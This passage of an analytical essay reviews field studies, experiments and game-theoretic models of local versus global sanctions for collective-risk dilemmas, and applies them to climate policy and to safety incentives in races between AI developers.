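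This arrangement avoids much of the second-order free-riding seen in the experiments. The official gains from punishing, so the village doesn't depend on someone being angry enough to punish others at their own expense. An official who keeps half the fines may be tempted to impose too many, but the people he fines also vote on who gets the job.

Some irrigation communities in Nepal use a different penalty. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) describes how villagers put a rule-breaker's cow in a pen in the middle of the village, where others may milk it until the owner pays a fine. The total penalty grows each day the owner refuses to pay, and the enforcers get free milk. Everyone knows whose cow it is, so the owner's reputation also suffers.

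### How far the field evidence goes

A 2005 study by Gibson, Williams and Elinor Ostrom provides stronger evidence on monitoring. It covered 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, and compared how often each group monitored its forest and punished rule-breakers with the forest's condition, as judged by users and by a forester. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that forest condition was more strongly correlated with regular monitoring than with the group's social ties, its dependence on the forest or whether it had a formal organisation. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people have more reason to guard a forest that is still valuable.

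A more basic objection to the design principles is that studying institutions that have lasted for centuries doesn't show how many others had the same rules and collapsed. Elinor Ostrom's book partly answers this by also covering failures, and Pedrazzini and colleagues report that later studies have supported the principles. But Ostrom acknowledged in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) that some self-governing communities succeed over long periods while others fail to prevent overuse. Historians have also disputed parts of her account of irrigation around Valencia, including the importance she gave to a meeting in 1435 that seems to have been routine.

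It is also unclear whether eight principles are enough. *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages* (Berkes, 2002) cites Arun Agrawal's estimate that about 35 factors may be critical to managing shared resources. A few dozen case studies can show that lasting self-government is possible, but with so many possible causes, they can't reliably show which rules made it last.

### From villages to the climate

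By 2009, governments had negotiated over greenhouse gases for decades without agreeing on cuts that were enforceable, efficient and fair. Elinor Ostrom argued in her World Bank paper that waiting for a global agreement was unreasonable, and that cities, states and regions should act as well. In *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, Cole (2015) credits her with leading the search for policies below the global level. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco later tested the idea with a formal model.

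She gave three main reasons to expect many centres to help. One is that cutting emissions often has local benefits. Insulation lowers a household's heating bill, and cycling to work improves the cyclist's health. Berkeley, California, offered to finance solar panels and energy-saving building work, with owners repaying the money through their property taxes over 20 years. Applicants claimed the entire $1.5 million pilot fund within 10 minutes.

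Such benefits can prompt action without any global sanction. But like the private returns on AI safety work, they motivate only part of what is needed.

Her second reason is that trust is easier to build in small and medium-sized units, where people can talk and watch one another, than between strangers on opposite sides of the world. Trust matters because people who fear that others are free-riding put more effort into appearing to comply. It helps explain cooperation within a city or state. To extend that cooperation to others, Ostrom relied on information networks and monitoring that would link the units at all levels.

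The third is experimentation. If several governments try different policies, others can copy what works, and a mistake does less damage than if everyone had adopted the same policy. Central bodies can make serious mistakes. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were close to collapse. Canada's government trusted its own flawed model, and in 1992 it had to ban cod fishing after the stock collapsed. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, some manufacturers produced a potent greenhouse gas called HFC-23 just to earn credits for destroying it. The payments exceeded €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would have cost only about €100 million.

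Elinor Ostrom did not conclude that the world could do without global policies, and she discussed the main objections to polycentric governance herself. One is leakage, where a rule in one place moves the harmful activity somewhere else. A European chemical firm facing a carbon price might shift production to a country without one. Leakage can also work through prices. If one region limits logging, timber becomes more expensive, and landowners elsewhere may clear more forest.

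Free-riding between centres is another problem, and she called it a major one. Many governments and companies were increasing their emissions while others paid to cut theirs. Inconsistent rules also make it harder to sell a clean technology across borders, so fewer companies may invest in developing it. She essentially replied that some reduction is better than none while the world waits. That is reasonable for emissions, where each tonne avoided helps a little, but much less so if success depends on reaching a threshold, as in the collective-risk dilemma.

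### The Western Climate Initiative

In the Western Climate Initiative, North American states and provinces tried to cut emissions together without waiting for their national governments. The governors of Arizona, California, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington signed the founding agreement on 26 February 2007, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Focus On*. Utah, Montana, British Columbia, Manitoba, Ontario and Quebec joined later. The members wanted to cut regional emissions to 15% below their 2005 level by 2020, Power Magazine reported. They planned to rely mainly on cap and trade, in which governments limit total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within that limit. Trading was due to begin in 2012.

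Governors could sign the agreement, but they generally needed their legislatures to create the market. Lawmakers in Oregon and Washington did not pass the necessary bills. Arizona's governor pulled her state out of the trading programme by executive order in February 2010, as KQED's *Another One Bites the Dust?* (2011) recounts. Utah's legislature passed resolutions in two successive years urging the governor to leave, citing the effect on the economy and consumers. Power Magazine reported that Utah then also withdrew.

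In November 2011 Arizona, Montana, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah and Washington formally left the initiative. Only California and the four provinces remained, according to Naylor Network, and British Columbia had not committed to trading. Mary Wood, a law professor at the University of Oregon, told Jefferson Public Radio (2013) that the initiative "really went nowhere".

Her verdict is a little harsh. California and Quebec, the only partners that stayed according to Wikipedia's *Western Climate Initiative*, linked their carbon markets in 2014. Ontario joined them in 2018 but cancelled its programme the same year. Washington opened its own carbon market in 2023, more than a decade after leaving the initiative. Because the initiative did not need all 11 members to take part, the willing ones could carry on after others dropped out.

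But California might have carried on without the initiative, since its legislature had already passed a law in 2006 to cut the state's emissions by 25% by 2020. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence that the initiative could keep members. The initiative had several centres and a shared target, but it lacked the sanctions that Elinor Ostrom had found in lasting village institutions. The states that left faced no penalty, and they still benefited from whatever California and Quebec did for the climate.

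A smaller plan in the north-east got further at first. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which ten states had joined by 2009, covered only power plants and aimed for a 10% cut by 2018. It held its third permit auction in March 2009, and the states could spend the proceeds on clean energy and local jobs. The lower target and the visible local benefits may both have made it easier to keep legislators' support, but two cases are too few to separate these effects from differences in regional politics.

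### Help and interference from above

Berkes concludes from several decades of research that neither local nor higher-level management works well alone. Caribbean flying fish, for example, range through the waters of at least six island nations, so a village that limits its own catch can't protect the stock from everyone else. The island nations need agreements with one another, but the villages still know the most about how their own members fish.

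Higher authorities can also destroy the local institutions they need. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 to slow deforestation. Villages lost the authority to enforce their own rules, and the government put no effective rules in their place, so in practice anyone could use the forests. In northern Ontario, a strong provincial agency took charge of wildlife early on, and by the 1980s the Cree, an indigenous people, had almost no local institutions for managing it. In northern Quebec, where the provincial agency was weak, Cree institutions survived and managed wildlife effectively.

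Governments can support local enforcement by recognising it in law. The James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement of 1975, for example, gave Cree hunters' and trappers' organisations legal authority over certain fish and wildlife. Recognition makes it easier for a group to enforce its rules against people who would otherwise ignore them, but a rule written into law is harder to change when conditions change. Berkes found many examples of higher authorities helping and harming local institutions, but no well-tested theory that would predict whether a new intervention will help or harm them.

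## Do many local sanctioning bodies sustain cooperation better than one global body?

In a 2013 model of climate agreements by Vasconcelos and colleagues, local sanctioning bodies did far better than a global one when players thought disaster unlikely, but nearly every group succeeded under either arrangement when players thought it fairly likely. The model kept the population, dilemma and fine the same and changed only the body that imposed the fine. Field cases cannot isolate the effect of having many sanctioning bodies in this way. Törbel had one association that fined its own villagers, the Western Climate Initiative had eleven governments and no fines, and the two differed in almost everything else.

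### The model

The game is the four-player collective-risk dilemma, again with an endowment of 1, a contribution of 0.1 and a target of three contributors. Players are cooperators, who contribute; free-riders, who do not; or punishers, who contribute and also pay a tax of 0.03 towards a sanctioning institution.

Let W be what a player expects to keep before paying for anything. It equals 1 if the group reaches its target and 1 − r if it does not, where r is the perceived risk. The payoffs are then:

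| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | W − 0.1 |
| Punisher | W − 0.1 − 0.03 |
| Free-rider | W − F |

F is 0.3 if a working institution covers the free-rider's group, and 0 otherwise.

A local institution fines every free-rider in its own group, and nobody else, if at least a quarter of the group's members are punishers. In a group of four, one punisher is enough. A global institution fines every free-rider in every group, but only if at least a quarter of the whole population are punishers. In a population of 100, that takes 25 punishers. With 24, the institution fines nobody and the punishers' taxes are wasted.

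In both versions the players meet in groups of four, and each group has its own target and its own disaster. The versions therefore differ in the size of the enforcer but not in the size of the agreement.

The players do not calculate their best strategy. Each strategy earns its average payoff over all the groups that could form at random from the population, and players tend to copy whatever earns more. At each step, one player reconsiders. With a probability of 1%, that player switches to a strategy at random. Otherwise the player looks at another randomly chosen person and copies them with probability

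1 / (1 + e^(−5d)),

where d is how much more the other person's strategy earns. If both earn the same, the chance of copying is one half. If the other earns 0.2 more, it is 73%. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this rule because governments disagree about long-term policies and often revise their decisions after seeing how others have fared.

A population of 100 can divide among three strategies in 5,151 ways. The model gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each of these states. Group achievement is the average share of successful groups across all the states, weighted by that time.

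### What a few punishers can do

Suppose 10 of the 100 players in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model are punishers. If groups of four form at random, about 35% of them contain at least one punisher, which is enough for a working local institution. The global institution needs 25 punishers, so it does not exist. These figures follow from the model's rules, but Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report them.

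A free-rider cares about the chance of landing in a group with a punisher. Multiplying that chance by 0.3 gives the expected fine:

| Punishers in 100 | Groups with a local institution | Expected fine, local | Expected fine, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 0.044 | 0 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 13 | 43% | 0.104 | 0 |
| 25 | 69% | 0.176 | 0.300 |
| 40 | 88% | 0.238 | 0.300 |

The expected fine exceeds the contribution of 0.1 once there are 13 punishers with local institutions, or 25 with a global one. Local institutions have the advantage only when there are fewer than 25 punishers. From 25 on, the global institution is stronger because it fines every free-rider, while local ones still leave 31% of groups uncovered.

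Even an expected fine below 0.1 can be enough to make contributing worthwhile, because contributing also reduces the risk of disaster. With random groups, the chance that a player's contribution is decisive is never much above 44%. At a perceived risk of 0.2, contributing therefore saves a player just under 0.09 on average at best, slightly less than its cost of 0.1. Without fines, a player at this level of risk earns more by free-riding, however many others contribute.

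A small expected fine closes that gap. With five punishers and local institutions, contributing yields a higher payoff than free-riding whenever between 41 and 86 of the 100 players contribute. With ten punishers, the range widens to between 20 and 95. With a global institution, contributing never yields a higher payoff with either five or ten punishers.

### How many groups succeed

At a perceived risk of 0.2, 56.6% of groups reached their target with local institutions, compared with 0.05% with a global one. The global institution failed because free-riding was widespread nearly all the time. Local institutions were still far from a complete solution, since more than four in ten groups fell short.

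At a perceived risk of 0.5, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%. The danger itself accounts for most of this result. The payoffs imply that, even without fines, contributing is the better choice when between about a third and nine tenths of the population contributes. If 91 of the 100 players contribute, about 96% of randomly formed groups reach the target, so neither kind of institution could improve the result much.

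Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a global institution was at best marginally better than none over the range of risks they tested. Local institutions also existed more of the time than global ones. Both kinds did better when players changed strategy at random more often, because these changes regularly supply new punishers.

In a separate test with only punishers and free-riders, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that weak local fines cut the pull towards free-riding by almost half, even with the perceived risk of disaster set to zero. The population spent a significant amount of time with free-riders in the minority. The test used 40 players in groups of ten, with a tax of 0.02 and a fine of 0.1. A punisher paid 0.12 in total, more than the 0.1 a free-rider could lose. Raising the tax eventually drove the punishers out, and they disappeared at a lower tax when the fine was small.

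### Why the global institution collapses

A global institution forms only once there are 25 punishers. Until then, a punisher among free-riders earns 0.13 less than everyone else, so punishers who appear at random soon switch to free-riding. Under the copying rule, such a population has only one or two punishers at a time on average, and it would need a long run of luck to reach 25. Under local institutions, the punishers' disadvantage shrinks as their number grows, because they reduce the free-riders' payoffs. With ten punishers, the disadvantage is already down to about 0.05.

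If the global institution does form, it soon eliminates free-riding, because a free-rider who pays the fine earns 0.17 less than a punisher and 0.2 less than a cooperator. Every group is then safe, and cooperators earn 0.9 while punishers earn 0.87. Cooperators earn more because they don't help fund the institution, and it has no fine for this second-order free-riding.

The number of punishers falls slowly, because a punisher who looks at a cooperator has a 54% chance of copying them, while a cooperator who looks at a punisher has a 46% chance of doing the same. The expected fine for free-riding stays at 0.3 as the number of punishers falls from 40 to 25, but losing one more cuts it to zero. Free-riding then becomes the better choice, and if perceived risk is low, the population returns to where it began.

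Cooperators also earn 0.03 more than punishers under local institutions, so these institutions erode in the same way. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that neither kind is immune to free-riding. But local institutions weaken gradually, because each lost punisher leaves only a few more groups without a working institution. Random changes of strategy also keep replacing some of the punishers. When nearly everyone contributes, the copying rule implies that losses and replacements balance at roughly six punishers in 100. That is too few for a global institution that needs 25, but it gives about 22% of groups of four a working local one. At a perceived risk of 0.2, this coverage makes contributing worthwhile as long as between 37 and 89 players contribute. A population of many cooperators, a few punishers and some free-riders can therefore last for a long time.

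### The size of the group

A group that includes the whole population has only one institution, so the difference between local and global must disappear as groups grow. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local institutions kept a significant advantage over a wide range of group sizes, although it was greatest when groups were small. Counting punishers again explains why. The required share stays at a quarter, but a larger group is less likely to reach it by chance when punishers are rare:

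| Group size | Punishers needed | Groups covered if 10 in 100 are punishers | Groups covered if 40 in 100 are punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 35% | 88% |
| 8 | 2 | 18% | 90% |
| 20 | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 100 | 25 | None | All |

When punishers are rare, chance spreads them unevenly across small groups, so some groups have enough to sustain cooperation. Larger groups resemble the population as a whole. If a tenth of the population are punishers, about a tenth of a large group will be too, and that is not enough. When punishers are plentiful, resembling the population is an advantage.

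Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore recommend building cooperation in many small groups first and attempting larger agreements later, if they are needed at all. They warn that larger groups are harder to coordinate, and cite the Western Climate Initiative as a local effort that started small and expanded. The initiative is an awkward example, because six states had already left it and it never had the kind of sanctions in the model.

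### Assumptions that favour local institutions

A quarter of a group of four is one person, so a single punisher can set up a local institution without persuading anyone else, while a global one requires 25 people to pay at the same time. The group size that Vasconcelos and colleagues chose for their main results therefore removes half of the coordination problem from the local version.

Local enforcement is also very cheap in the model. One punisher's tax of 0.03 funds a fine of 0.3 on every free-rider in the group, or 0.9 in total if there are three. In most of the laboratory experiments, each unit spent on punishment took only about three units from the person punished. The model leaves out the fixed costs of real enforcement, so an institution that serves 100 players gains no cost advantage from its size.

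*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses less generous assumptions. Its groups have eight members and need six contributors to reach the target. A local institution can work only if at least two members each pay a tax of 0.03. If a tenth of the population are punishers, only about 18% of groups have the two punishers they need.

The fines also depend on the money raised. The institution doubles what punishers pay in and divides that total equally among the group's free-riders as a fine. Two punishers raise 0.06, so the fines total 0.12. If the other six members are all free-riders, each loses only 0.02, much less than the 0.1 they save by free-riding. A free-rider loses the full 0.12 only if there are no others in the group. In the 2013 model, each free-rider would have lost 0.3 whether there were six free-riders or one.

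Garrido and colleagues report the perceived risk at which about half of all groups succeed:

| Local institution | Perceived risk at which half of groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Fines | 0.695 |
| Rewards | 0.675 |
| Fines or rewards, by vote | 0.640 |

In this model, local fines lower the required risk by only 0.06, whereas in the 2013 model they were enough for more than half of groups to succeed at a perceived risk of just 0.2. The two models differ in several ways, including the population (140 players instead of 100) and a copying rule that makes players less sensitive to differences in earnings. No single change explains the whole gap, but the comparison shows that how much local fines help depends heavily on how strong they are and how easily a group can set them up.

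Garrido and colleagues compared local designs to see which works best, but they did not model a global institution. The case for local institutions over a global one therefore still depends on the earlier work.

### Letting each group vote

In the version with voting, an institution's supporters are either punishers or rewarders. Both contribute to the target and pay the tax. If a group has at least two supporters, the majority of them decides whether the tax money funds fines for free-riders or payments to everyone who contributed. If they tie, the money is split equally between the two uses.

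Voting helps because it lets a population of free-riders reach cooperation through either rewards or punishment. An institution that could only reward or only punish would rule out one of these routes. Garrido and colleagues simulated populations of 70 that started close to universal free-riding, with a perceived risk of 0.8. Cooperation usually grew through an initial rise in rewarders. For every five populations that took this route, about one reached cooperation through a rise in punishers.

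At this level of risk, the populations tended to settle at 52 cooperators, 7 rewarders, 6 punishers and 5 free-riders. Most players left others to pay for enforcement, but the 13 rewarders and punishers were enough to give some groups a working institution. At a perceived risk below 0.5, however, voting did not sustain cooperation, and nearly all players free-rode most of the time.

### Rewards or fines?

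Rewards did slightly better than fines in the 2025 model, and other models help explain why. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) gives every group a fixed budget for incentives. It assumes that the institution already exists and is funded, so nobody has to pay a tax.

A fixed budget has a larger effect on each person when it is split among fewer people. In the main comparison, a group of ten has 0.25 to spend on rewards or fines, and contributing costs 0.1. If only two members contribute, a reward gives each of them 0.125, which more than covers their cost, while a fine takes only about 0.03 from each of the eight free-riders. If eight members contribute, a reward gives each of them about 0.03, while a fine takes 0.125 from each of the two free-riders.

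Rewards are therefore better at starting cooperation, and fines are better at maintaining it. Góis and colleagues calculated that an institution should reward until half the population contributes and then switch entirely to fines, if money is equally effective when spent on either. When the perceived risk was low, switching too late did much less harm than switching too early, so an institution that cannot observe contributions well should continue rewarding for longer. Combining rewards and fines helped most when groups needed many contributors and players thought the risk was low. In easier conditions, rewards alone did almost as well.

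Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, replaced the punishers in the 2013 set-up with "executors", who pay the same tax but can fund fines, rewards or a mixture. At a perceived risk of 0.2, group achievement was 56.60% with local institutions that only fined, matching the 2013 result, and 99.87% with local institutions that only rewarded. With a global institution, group achievement was 0.07% whether it only fined or only rewarded.

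The 99.87% depends on an extremely generous payment, which makes it a weaker argument for rewards than it appears. Every contributor in a group with an executor receives 0.3. Executors always qualify, because their own presence creates the institution. They pay 0.13 and get back 0.3, so they earn 0.17 more than a free-rider in the same group, whatever anyone else does. This removes the dilemma for anyone willing to become an executor. A group with one executor and three cooperators pays out 1.2 in rewards from a tax of 0.03, and the model doesn't include a source for the rest of the money.

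The global result is unchanged because executors receive nothing until there are 25 of them. With 25 or more, a reward of 0.3 for contributing creates the same difference in earnings as a fine of 0.3 for free-riding, so players copy one another in the same way.

Sun and colleagues also tested incentives that depended on the funds raised, as in the 2025 model. Rewards alone still did better than fines or any mixture, and local institutions still did better than a global one. But the improvement over having no institution was smaller. In one comparison, group achievement stayed close to zero whatever the mix of rewards and fines when the institution only doubled its supporters' money, but rewards helped considerably when it multiplied the money by a larger factor.

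This differs from Góis and colleagues' finding that a combination of rewards and fines worked best. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to budgets. Their institutions have no overall limit on spending on incentives, while a fixed budget forces a choice between rewarding contributors and fining free-riders. They add that rewards may also do well because the executors receive them, while those who pay for fines get nothing back. They have not tested this explanation, and they note that in a 2021 model of AI development by Han and colleagues, peer punishment improved safety more than peer rewards did.

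Group achievement also leaves out the cost of incentives, so a group counts as successful however much its members spent to get there. As the long punishment experiments showed, a fine costs almost nothing once everyone contributes, whereas a reward has to be paid to every contributor every time. The models may therefore make rewards look more attractive than they would be to the people funding them.

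### A test with students

Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested rewards and sanctions on 396 students in Germany, in groups of nine. Each student started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed less than €180 in total, its members had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

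Some groups played as a single unit. Others were split into three fixed subgroups of three students, and each subgroup had a target of €60. In one version, members of a subgroup received a bonus if it came close to its target, and the bonus rose to €8 each if it reached the target. In another, the subgroups could vote to sanction one another. Each member of the sanctioning subgroup paid €0.50, and each member of the sanctioned subgroup lost €2. A final version had subgroups but no bonuses or sanctions.

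The groups with bonuses contributed significantly more than the undivided groups and on average exceeded the €180 target. Milinski and Marotzke take this as support for Elinor Ostrom's view that local benefits can add up to a global solution. However, these groups had both subgroups and bonuses, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The experimenters paid the bonuses, which averaged €6.40 per student, or nearly €58 per group. They meant the bonuses to represent the energy costs a community saves by investing in a more efficient power plant, so the result applies only where cutting emissions brings similar savings.

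Subgroups used sanctions about nine times per game, mostly against those that contributed least, but total contributions were no higher than in the version with subgroups alone. The sanctions hit every member of a subgroup, including those who had paid their share. After a first sanction caused by one free-rider, the two fair members gave €1.97 a round on average, compared with €2.37 for similar players in games without sanctions. This drop offset the increase in what free-riders gave. Contributions rose significantly in the next round only when both of the other subgroups sanctioned the same one, and the effect soon faded.

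Milinski and Marotzke present this as evidence against the 2013 prediction, but they tested a different institution. In the model, a local body fines only the free-riders in its own group, whereas in the experiment outsiders fined the whole group. The result is a reason for caution about collective penalties, such as trade sanctions on a country for the conduct of one of its companies, but it provides little evidence about a body that punishes its own members.

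The experiment also dropped one of the model's most important assumptions, that a group is safe once it reaches its own target, whatever happens elsewhere. The students were safe only if all three subgroups together raised €180, so each subgroup depended on outsiders whom its own sanctions could not reach. That is closer to the situation with the climate and, possibly, with a catastrophe caused by AI.

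Dividing a population into groups may also have benefits that do not depend on sanctions. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2019) models voluntary cooperation when players can form several coalitions instead of one. Cooperation was higher with many coalitions because members could more easily see what an additional contribution achieved. This held for different kinds of shared goods and different relationships between contributions and benefits. The 2013 comparison does not capture this effect because its players were in groups of four under both the local and the global institution. Replacing one worldwide agreement with many smaller ones would change the groups as well as the enforcers.

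## How does the answer change with perceived risk?

In the 2013 model, local sanctions made a large difference when players put the risk of disaster at 0.2 and hardly any at 0.5. Every group that reaches its target counts as a success in the model, even if the danger was too small to justify the cost. AI developers could also overspend on precautions. The value of sanctions therefore depends on how people respond to a given risk and whether they have judged it correctly.

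### The same game at three levels of risk

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the collective-risk dilemma as an experiment. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later reran part of it, describes the design. Players in groups of six each had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost what they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

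When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target and the other five came close. One of ten reached it at 50%, and none did at 10%.

The payoffs explain much of this pattern. If a group reached the target exactly, its members kept €20 each on average. If nobody contributed, each member could expect €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The groups at 10% were therefore right not to contribute if they cared only about money. At 50%, reaching the target exactly and contributing nothing had the same expected value. At 90%, half the groups missed the target, which was a real failure because reaching it was worth five times as much as contributing nothing.

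Whether a risk is high or low depends on the cost of avoiding it. The break-even risk, above which a group gains from reaching its target, was 50% in this experiment because reaching the target took half of everyone's money. It was only 7.5% in the 2013 model, because contributing cost a tenth of a player's endowment and one of the four players could free-ride. The experiment's 90% risk was therefore 1.8 times the break-even level, while the model's "low" risk of 20% was 2.7 times, so by this measure the experiment's players had less reason to contribute.

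Jiang and colleagues tested fines in Wenzhou at the break-even risk of 50%. A student who contributed the required 10 units kept 10 for certain, while a student in a group that contributed nothing could expect 10 on average. Fines that brought a group to its target therefore removed the risk without raising expected earnings.

### Not knowing how much is enough

Milinski and colleagues told their players exactly how much they had to collect. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens without that knowledge, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Groups cooperated well when they knew the dangerous threshold, even if they did not know how much damage crossing it would do, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds. Groups often avoided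 disaster when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

The four-player game shows why the location of the threshold matters so much. Suppose the perceived risk is 0.3 and everyone knows that three contributors are needed. A player who expects exactly two others to contribute can avert an expected loss of 0.3 by paying 0.1. If the required number could instead be one, two, three or four, with equal probability, each contribution raises the chance of success by a quarter, whatever the others do, and saves the contributor only 0.075. Free-riding is then always the better choice for each player, although each contribution saves the group 0.3 in total. An expected fine of just over 0.025 for free-riding would make contributing the better choice, and nobody would need to know the threshold to impose it.

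*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) analyses games in which the risk can fall along any curve as contributions rise. The shape of the curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. For AI, nobody knows how much safety work would be enough, or whether the danger disappears at a single amount. AI is therefore more like the uncertain version of the game than the one in the 2013 model.

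How much players could lose also matters. *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) models a disaster that destroys other property as well as the endowment, as a flood can destroy a farmer's house along with the harvest. If the endowment is 1 and the other property is worth a, then at a risk of r a decisive contribution saves r(1 + a) on average instead of r. With groups of five, a target of three contributors and a contribution of 0.1, cooperation cannot last at a risk of 0.2 when a is zero. The formulas imply that it can last in a large, well-mixed population once a exceeds about a third. Sustaining cooperation took far more property when players interacted only with their neighbours. If the loss is their own, a small chance of a very large loss can therefore motivate people as strongly as a large chance of a small one.

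### A race for one large prize

The collective-risk dilemma leaves out the reward for finishing before everyone else. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race for that reward. Two developers must each complete a number of steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that follows safety precautions pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. One that skips them avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability q of losing everything it has gained.

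If the race is short, the prize dwarfs anything the developers earn along the way. Only the prize, the speeds and the risk then matter. For s = 1.5, the average payoffs per round are as follows, in units of the prize divided by the number of steps:

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.5(1 − q) | 0.75(1 − q) |

Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish sooner and may lose everything. If only one developer is unsafe, it always beats the safe one.

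Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if 0.5 exceeds 0.75(1 − q), which requires a risk q above one third. For any speed s, this break-even risk is 1 − 1/s. However, developers copy whichever strategy earns more, as in the 2013 model, instead of choosing as a pair. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, safe developers do better only if 0.5 exceeds 2.25(1 − q), which requires a risk above 0.78. For any speed, this threshold is 1 − 1/(3s).

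The two bounds create three regions:

| Risk | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | Behaviour that copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | Safe |

When the risk is below 0.33, developers do better by moving fast, both individually and collectively. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between these values, developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but copying one another leads them to skip precautions. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they find that in a short race regulation is needed only there.

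The zone is wider when cutting corners saves less time. If skipping safety makes a developer only 10% faster, the zone covers risks from 0.09 to 0.70. It also widens with more competitors, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everyone else. With five developers and s = 1.5, the upper bound rises to 0.94 while the lower bound stays at 0.33.

In a very long race, the prize matters less than the income from each step, and developers can be too cautious. Han and colleagues often use a market worth 4 per step and a safety cost of 1. With these values and no monitoring, their formulas imply that developers earn more from skipping precautions at any risk below 50%. However, a strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival's last move has the advantage at any risk above 25%. AI companies earn money from each model they release and may also hope for a much larger prize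 later, so neither extreme describes them exactly.

"Better for the developers" is also a seriously limited standard. The model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so a race with a 30% chance of disaster can count as good for society. Han and colleagues tested a version in which the disaster also hurts the safe rival, and the bounds for a short race did not change because the safe rival had already lost the prize and had almost nothing left to lose. This version still leaves out everyone outside the race. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by nine times the value of the prize, the same calculation would put the lower bound at about 3% instead of 33%.

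### When fines help and when they backfire

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added punishment and rewards to the short race. Punishment reduces a developer's speed instead of taking its money. A safe developer that sees a rival cutting corners on safety can slow the rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but also loses some speed itself.

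In the middle region, fines reduced unsafe behaviour even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target. In most games about shared goods, fines must hurt the target much more than the punisher to work. But in a race for one large prize, a punisher that stops both itself and an unsafe rival loses little, because it was going to lose anyway, while the rival loses the whole prize.

When risk is below the middle region, the same power to punish does harm. Suppose s is 1.5 and a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1.0 from its unsafe rival. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher wins whether the risk is 60% or 10%, because the punishment changes only the speeds. At 60%, a switch to safe development raises the developers' average payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. At 10%, the same switch lowers the payoff from 0.675 to 0.5, a loss of about a quarter. Han and colleagues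 call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoided this problem. A developer that gives rewards slows itself down to speed up safe rivals. Safe developers that accept this help but give none always do better than the rewarders, and so replace them. When the risk is low, unsafe developers can then take over again, which is the better result by the model's standard. But in the middle region, rewards were usually less effective than fines, except when the rewarder gave up a lot of speed and the recipient gained even more. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows the level of risk, and sanctions when there is good early evidence that it is high.

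That evidence may come late. The effects of a technology are often hard to predict until many people use it, and by then it is hard to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980.

### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator that does not know the risk could let developers choose whether to accept the threat of punishment. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can promise each other to be safe, and the agreement exists only if both promise. If one breaks the agreement, its rival or an outside institution can slow that developer down. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty, but developers that wanted an agreement also skip precautions when they race against it.

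Because of this last rule, an open refuser can no longer beat a safe rival and take the whole prize. It has to race another unsafe developer, and earns 0.75(1 − q) when s is 1.5. Two developers that keep their promises earn 0.5 each. Ignoring the cost of making an agreement, keeping the promise therefore earns more than refusing exactly when the risk exceeds one third. Developers as a group also benefit from safety above that same threshold.

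The simulations fit this reasoning. At low risk, most developers openly refused to promise safety. At the lower end of the middle region of risk, most promised, kept their promises and punished those who did not. At higher risks, developers that were safe without any agreement were the most common. The results were similar when an institution imposed the penalties. Weak punishment let some developers promise safety and then cheat, so the promises still needed credible sanctions.

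*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that sanctions limited to broken promises reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle region of risk without suppressing useful work at low risk.

Voluntary promises are less attractive if a disaster can hurt people outside the race, because the freedom to refuse is harmless only where the developers bear the losses. The only penalty for a developer that refuses is that its rival becomes unsafe too, which could increase the danger to everyone else.

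### Perceived risk and actual risk

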